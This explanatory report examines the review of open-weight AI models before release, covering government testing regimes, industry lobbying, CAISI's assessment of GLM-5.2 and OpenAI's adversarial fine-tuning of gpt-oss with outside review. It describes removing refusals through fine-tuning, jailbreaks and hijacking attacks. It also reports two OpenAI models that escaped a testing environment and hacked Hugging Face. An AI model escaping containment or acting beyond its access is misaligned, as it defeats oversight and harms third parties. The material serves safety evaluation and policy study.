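# Reviewing AI models before their weights are published

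## What publishing weights means and why it cannot be undone

Pre-publication review of an AI model means finding out what the model can do, and what other people could make it do, before its developer releases it for the public to download. Meta, DeepSeek, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released models this way. Anyone can copy and change such a model, and nobody can recall the copies, so a reviewer who wants to affect the release has to act beforehand. People disagree about whether outsiders should review these models, how thorough the review should be, and how much power reviewers should have over the result.

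A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the program turns the text it receives into the text it produces. A developer who publishes a model is mainly publishing a file of these weights. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text until the model works well. This takes enormous computing power, but anyone with the finished file can skip training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so the common label "open source" is often inaccurate.

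Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost at least $300,000 before the cost of servers. Rounding each weight to a single byte reduces this to 8 processors and about $200,000. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer. Anyone can therefore download a large model's weights, but many people lack the hardware to run it, although they can often rent it.

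### What a host controls

The alternative to a download is hosted access. The user types into a web page, or a customer's program sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. The weights never leave those servers. Because every request passes through machines that the developer runs, the developer can go on supervising the model after launch. It can also surround the model with safeguards, meaning measures against misuse. Some safeguards sit inside the model, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, and others sit around it, such as filters and monitoring. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls that a host has and a publisher gives up. With the safeguards added, the comparison looks like this:

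| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can watch for misuse and investigate it | Ends: the developer sees nothing |
| Accounts | The host can check who its customers are, slow them down or block them | Ends: there are no accounts |
| Filters on requests and answers | The host runs them, out of the user's reach | The user can switch them off |
| Trained refusals | The host can strengthen them at any time | They come with the file and last until someone trains them away |
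| Patches | The host can change the model for every user | The developer can offer a new version, and the old one goes on working |
| Withdrawal | The host can return to an earlier version or end the service | Ends: the developer can only stop offering the file |

A developer that publishes weights often hosts the same model too, and it keeps all of these controls on its own servers. They are less effective once the weights are public, because a blocked user can download the model instead.

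*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The paper puts that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If someone had found a similar flaw in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but could not have forced them to.

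### What happens to the copies

People usually modify popular models. They fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of data, or merge its weights with those of another model. They also quantize it, storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or connect it to tools so that it can act as an agent. Many then upload the result under a new name, and others modify that version in turn. Public repositories now hold millions of models, and according to Toh and Jain, a substantial share of them descend from relatively few original releases.

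Open release is meant to allow much of this modification, but some of it is harmful. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. When many people modify a model in turn, any of them can plant a hidden flaw, and it is hard to establish afterwards who is responsible for the harm.

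Once a model's weights are published, people can modify it, so the models in use come to differ from the one reviewers tested. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original does not carry over to its derivatives. That seems right for derivatives whose makers set out to change the model's behaviour, but it is probably too strong for others, such as quantized copies, which presumably still behave much like the original. The obvious response is a tampering test, in which testers modify the model before release to learn what others could make it do, though people dispute how well this predicts what strangers with more time will achieve.

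### The asymmetry

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date, but nobody can make the model closed again after that. Holding the weights back for a month therefore leaves both options available at the end of the month, while publishing them today rules out keeping the model closed.

This is a reason to be careful about the order of steps, but people sometimes overstate it. Hosted release is not fully reversible either. Withdrawing a model does not undo what people did with it while it was available, and thieves may copy weights that the developer never meant to publish. Developers also keep a little influence after publication. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model,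 and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. These remedies are modest, and they work worst on the people of most concern, since someone who took the model to misuse it has no reason to accept the replacement.

The value of waiting also depends on what is already public. If an equally capable model is free to download elsewhere, keeping the weights private protects very little. Marginal risk is the usual term for the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model well ahead of every other open model adds the most risk, so being unable to withdraw its weights matters most.

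A review that delays a release also delays the benefits of openness. Researchers can study an open model without asking its maker for permission. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the state of the art. UK AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with widespread testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train, and communities can adapt it to languages that the large providers neglect. A hospital or a law firm can run it on its own machines and keep confidential records in-house. Solaiman and colleagues add that a local copy stays the same, whereas a host may change or retire the version a customer relies on. Running a model locally also helps with defence. A power company's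 security staff can search their own code for weaknesses without sending it to an outside supplier, and can carry on when the supplier is unreachable or refuses the task.

### How outsiders test closed models now

Governments already test AI models before launch, but the main American arrangement developed around hosted models. It centres on a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar. The unit signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind,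 Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

NIST's announcement of the May agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes developers giving CAISI access to models before their public release. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently supply a variant of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure its skill. An ordinary model may refuse to break into a computer network, and the tester then learns very little about whether it could. Specialists from other parts of government may take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

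Then CAISI shares its findings with the developer. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements" and announced no power to delay or stop a launch. The developer decides what to fix. The agreements also provide for further assessment of the public version after launch.

That last step makes sense because a host can act on the results. In the GPT-4o episode, the release was followed by an outside finding and then a reversal. With an open-weight model, the same finding could still warn users, help defenders prepare and inform the developer's next release, but it would not change existing copies. The same limit applies to CAISI's published evaluation of China's DeepSeek, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions, however damning such a report may be.

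Voluntary improvement also depends on hosting, though less visibly. Suppose CAISI reports a worrying result two days before a launch. The developer of a hosted model can tighten a filter, launch on time and repair the model itself the following month. The developer of an open-weight model has no filter that users can't remove, so it must change the weights before the launch, delay the launch, or publish the model with the flaw.

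Publishing weights also changes what the variant without safeguards represents. The public should never get this variant of a hosted model, and testers have to judge their results together with the safeguards that the developer will put back. When the weights are open, the variant is close to what a determined user will soon have, since, in UK AISI's judgement, people can remove safeguards from open weights quickly and cheaply. Tests of it may even understate the danger, because users can also train the model to do new things. UK AISI therefore recommends that auditors of open-weight models get full access and measure the worst a model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

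Early access is the only step that works much the same for open-weight models as for hosted ones, so reviewers must rely on it for nearly everything the other steps help with when a model is hosted. CAISI would need more staff and money than it has to do that work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

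### Four questions for any review

Anyone building a review for open-weight models would have to settle who tests, with what access, for how long, and who decides. They could find partial answers to each question in the arrangements for closed models.

The tester could be the developer alone or an external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's own tests. Governments disagree about which of them should go first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI did. The US review leaves out open-weight models from US companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

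A tester's access can range from the ordinary hosted product, to a variant without safeguards, to the weights themselves. More access lets the tester find more, but it also puts the weights within reach of more people. A leak would publish the model before the review had finished.

The review window runs from an external evaluator's first access to the publication of the weights. An executive order of June 2026 provides a comparison with closed models. It asks developers of the models most capable at cyberattack to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive them. Those partners have the model before the general public does, so the scheme is a simple form of staged release, in which access widens in steps. If 30 days are too few, testers of a hosted model can finish their work after the launch, but testers of an open-weight model who run out of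 time can only report on a model that has already been widely copied.

Release criteria are conditions, ideally fixed before testing starts, that determine whether and how the developer publishes the weights. The June order has a related threshold, a classified standard for which models the government asks to see. The director of the National Security Agency both sets that standard and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The developer still decides whether to launch the model, because the order, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, permits or preclearance for AI models.

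## The case for publishing without prior review

The US government asks to see some closed AI models before launch, but not open-weight models. Dozens of companies campaigned for lenient treatment of open weights in the summer of 2026, and policy writers have since added other arguments. Few of them object to testing itself. Most argued against measures harsher than a review, such as a ban on Chinese models, so only some of their points apply to a 30-day review.

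### The campaign of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, connected the letter with Kimi K3, a strong open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled about a week earlier. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that the United States should judge its position in AI by whether it builds "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector". Anthropic did not sign, but according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI did over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models.

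Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 100 companies and foundations. Its founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems". It instead proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, and "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation". Nvidia does not specify who should evaluate the models or whether evaluation should happen before publication. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells processors that people use to run downloaded models.

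Nearly 200 American startups made a narrower request through the newly formed Little Tech Association. Their letters urged the Trump administration not to block Chinese open-weight models and warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Reviewing American models before publication would not affect the Chinese models these startups want to keep using.

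One proposal from the same side of the debate even includes prior review. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, argues that American companies publish weights too irregularly for anyone to plan around them. It proposes giving competing labs an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations".

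### The June order and the August framework

The US review is based on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and then directs several agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one capable enough at cyberattack to qualify for the review, which lasts up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose together which trusted partners receive the model next.

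A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, calls the final figure a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

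The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials made that distinction two months later, in a framework they discussed with company staff at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. It excludes open models and states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. Developers of closed models should submit a version close to the one they plan to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it.

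Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards, so an exemption still has some value.

The White House declined to comment on the framework, so most explanations for the exemption come from observers. TechCentral.ie suggests that officials wanted to keep the country competitive with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks the administration is "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Supporting open models was already the administration's policy, set out a year earlier in the *2025 AI Action Plan*.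 The timing of Nvidia's meetings with officials suggests, but does not prove, that the company had influence. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries the week before the framework meeting. Nvidia staff took part in the framework meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

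The exemption may not last. Mitchell's sources said that officials told the companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, WIRED reported on 12 August a plan to include such models once they reach frontier-level capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have carried out this plan, because the framework was still secret in September. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to release it.

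In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but even binding versions would not, as reported, let the government examine open weights before publication.

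### Safeguards that users can remove

One argument against review is that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals. Both sides accept this. CAISI, the American testing centre, acknowledges it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and so does Hedlin (2026), a supporter of open weights, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Suppose a panel spends a month confirming that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, and someone removes the refusals a week after publication. The panel's certificate no longer describes the version that the most worrying users have. The review has achieved very little, and the certificate may reassure people who ought to stay worried.

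This is a good reason not to certify safeguards, but a review can also measure capability, meaning what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Removing the refusals leaves the capability in place. If a model can't turn a software flaw into a working attack, its refusals to help with one hardly matter. If it can, and anyone can remove the refusals, the developer needs some other reason to think publication is acceptable. The weaker the safeguards, the more the decision depends on capability, which strengthens the case for measuring it before publication.

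The argument also assumes that safeguards will stay as weak as they are now. Hedlin hopes that American researchers will develop guardrails that users cannot easily strip out and ways to remove dangerous capabilities from the weights. Reviewers would then have protections worth testing, and could test these protections by trying to undo them.

### Weights from abroad

A national review covers only developers who answer to that nation's government and, if it is voluntary, only those who care what the government thinks. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models. Manhattan Institute writers say Chinese labs are already the global default for open weights. If review led American developers to publish less, users would download more Chinese models. Hedlin argues that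 this would make the world less safe by increasing its dependence on models with weaker protections.

This objection is close to decisive for an American model that only matches the best Chinese one, because publishing it adds little risk. It is weaker for a model that is well ahead. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. An American company that published weights as capable as the best closed model would therefore give everyone abilities that they couldn't get from Chinese weights for some months. Foreign competition supports a threshold that exempts models no stronger than those already public, but not an exemption for every model whose weights will be open.

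Observers also disagree about whom the exemption helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Most of the best open models are Chinese, so a framework that burdens only closed American models spares their main foreign competitors. The administration has considered other measures against those competitors, including export controls, liability for American companies that host Chinese models, and an official advisory against using them. These could reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States.

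### Defenders who run their own models

The alliance's best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, by two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed testing environment. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. Nvidia says closed AI tools blocked the forensic work because they could not tell attackers from defenders. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions, and contained the intrusion.

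Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If it had waited 30 days, the weights would have come out on 16 July, three days after the last of those actions. So a review could have left Hugging Face without the model at the time, although it could presumably have used an older open model, and no American rule would have bound Z.ai anyway.

The episode is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having capable open models. It is much weaker evidence about whether to test those models before publication, because a defender who gets a model a month later can still run it privately and adapt it. Attackers can also run and adapt it. Nvidia replies that the risks "do not disappear in closed systems", and the models responsible at Hugging Face were closed. That seems a reason to test closed models as well, which the framework already invites developers to allow. The remaining disagreement is about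 whether defenders lose more from the month of delay than attackers do.

### The burden on small developers

A large company with lawyers and a Washington office can absorb a month of government testing more easily than a startup can. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Secrecy adds to the imbalance because, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, only the big companies have read the rules. A burdensome review would also put competition at risk. Writers at the Manhattan Institute observe that when weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and rivalry between hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

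The exemption hasn't settled these worries. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some fear that being left out will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". An optional review might therefore be more useful to a small developer than no review.

The size of the burden depends on where officials set the threshold. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, and the same would be true of a review that covered only the most capable open models. Most developers able to train such models are large. A startup that builds on published weights would have nothing to submit, though it would wait longer for new weights. The objection is more serious if the threshold is vague or secret, because a small firm can't plan for a rule it doesn't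 know. Publishing the rule would remove much of that disadvantage, but the cost of testing would remain.

### Testing after publication

Once a model's weights are published, far more people can examine it than could sit on any review panel, and they don't have to finish by launch day. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which announced that the open-source body was joining Nvidia's alliance, makes a similar point about giving defenders "greater visibility and control". CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is an example of this scrutiny, and NIST also lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3.

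CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not have given it a specially prepared version. It chose the compressed copy that Z.ai itself seems to serve to customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that its setup worked. It then compared the model with others on a range of tests. Four of them give the pattern, with scores in per cent:

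| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

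GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed American models on science questions but fell well behind them on hacking and software. CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). The chance of success is even when θ equals δ and rises as θ increases. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On a separate cyber scale, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

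The public would have known much less about GLM-5.2 without an outside tester. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's own software test, which the models had not seen in training, put it well below Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

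CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused across 10 tasks that involved building a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

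CAISI describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts. They did not try a version with the trained refusals removed, although they knew users could make one. When measuring capability, they switched off the closed American models' outer filters. GLM-5.2's hacking scores are probably a fair measure of the model as published, since it never refused the exploit tasks that CAISI checked. The scores don't show how much better it might become if someone trained it to hack.

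An assessment like this can warn companies and defenders, but it can't lead to a fix the way testing open-source software does. Users of that software install a fix because the flaw endangers them. GLM-5.2's users don't have that reason, because its skill at building attacks endangers other people.

CAISI finished testing on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and released the results on 17 July. Testing of this scope would have fitted within the 30 days that the June order allows for closed models, if Z.ai had been willing to wait and to share the weights. A review that also tried to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for hacking would need more time.

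## The case for developer testing with outside checks on the method

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its weights were public and did not try retraining it to make it more dangerous. A model's developer can try this retraining before publication. One view is therefore that the developer should run the tests and decide whether to publish, while outsiders check whether its method is sound.

The developer already holds the weights, so it doesn't have to send them to anyone. It also has the processors, the training software and the engineers who know how the model responds to further training. An outside body with fewer of these would probably mount a weaker attack and underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve. Outside reviewers can read a test plan in less time than it would take to repeat the experiment, and if they spot a mistake early enough, the developer can correct it before the results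 come in. The drawback is that the developer is judging its own model and usually wants to publish it.

OpenAI followed roughly this approach with gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for additional safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The tests focused on the larger model. OpenAI published the weights of both on 5 August.

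OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, track dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for High in any category. OpenAI then asked whether a capable attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology or cyberattack, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company did not try to raise the model's ability at self-improvement because it thought the model was too far from High for a little extra training to matter.

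*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker, a person or group with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took the attacker's role and used the company's best training methods.

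The researchers first produced a version that almost never refused a request and was otherwise about as capable as before. For biology, they trained the model further on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system and finding a hidden string. They kept the professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks for the final test. They did not release the modified models.

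They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 was presumably below High too. The biology results were as follows:

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
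| Tacit knowledge: things known mainly to people who have done the work | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the 54% baseline |
| Long questions about making biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Above the rough baseline of 20% |
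| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from better browsing.

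The cyber training achieved very little. On the professional puzzles, the modified model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. Neither model could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. They failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

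OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. The company also decided that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art among open models, and published it.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead, which is the more cautious error. But the result also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI then used them as evidence that gpt-oss added little. The same model would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to High even if no single release looked like a big change.

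### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's published account, OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had modified in the same way. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. The draft contained preliminary results for o4-mini only. OpenAI had not yet attacked gpt-oss, so the reviewers could still influence the experiment.

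OpenAI limited what the outside reviewers could propose. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either help bring out the model's dangerous abilities or add a test of them. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent.

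METR noticed that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time and had fallen short only on ProtocolQA. If a modified gpt-oss had passed that test, it would have been much harder to describe as below High. METR asked for checks on the test itself and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and ran all the models again. It also added training material aimed at the same skill and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not online. The modified model still fell short of the experts on both tests. This is good evidence for reviewing methods, because outsiders made the attack stronger and the measurement more accurate, and the conclusion did not change.

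How much of METR's advice OpenAI followed depends on who is counting. METR understood the model card to mean that the company had adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations. METR's own table adds up to 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |

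By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations and part of the other. In the model card, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent, but gives no separate total for METR.

OpenAI had asked for changes it could make in 14 business days and then made only about half of them, which matters more than the difference between 8 and 9. Some of its reasons were sensible. For example, it declined to repeat every test with a more elaborate setup because partial trials had suggested that the gains would be small. It also rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. Keeping ProtocolQA was the more cautious choice if the aim was to have a demanding test of lab skills, but it also kept a test that models had to pass before counting as High.

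### What the reviewers could not see

METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely attacks and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", meaning ones fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, explain the reasoning behind them or describe how it had registered them.

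On the tacit-knowledge test, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert and none matched the experts' consensus answers, so whether the models passed depends on which threshold OpenAI used. The published descriptions of the ProtocolQA baseline also differ. Wallace and colleagues call the 54% the score of an 80th-percentile expert, but in the model card OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus score. METR could check whether the attack was strong enough to reveal the model's abilities, but not whether the resulting scores were on the safe side of OpenAI's threshold.

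METR also did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing its weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This is fairly ordinary for an open-weight model, and the start-up need not intend any harm.

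METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, so readers cannot tell what the company changed on a point that METR still regards as unresolved. Confidentiality is reasonable for details that would help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for a benchmark cut-off score, from which an attacker would learn very little.

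Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided to publish using internal frameworks and "without external oversight". That describes the decision fairly, but the tests less fairly, since outsiders influenced them. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's process was voluntary, and its main competitors in open models did not have to match it.

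### Which attacker to assume

The choice of attacker can settle the result before testing starts, and developers have chosen very differently. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model with 32 billion weights. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and so it left malicious fine-tuning out. It tested the model as published against three open-weight models that people could already download:

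| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: professional hacking puzzles solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Hack The Box: machines fully broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private exploit tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| BioLP-Bench: finding mistakes in lab protocols, % | 17.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test: solving problems in lab work, % | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 40.7 |

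Meta concluded that its model was no more dangerous than the others and rated the risk "moderate" under its own framework. It had already given this reasoning in the model's technical report, *CWM* (2025).

The assumption about the attacker is a mistake for an open-weight model. Only one person needs to know how to fine-tune the model, because that person can upload the modified copy for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues report that after gpt-oss was released, people made hundreds of versions without its refusals. Meta accepts that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it to future reports. It also observed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking puzzle instead of trying to solve it, possibly because of their safety training. Fine-tuning could remove that habit and raise the scores.

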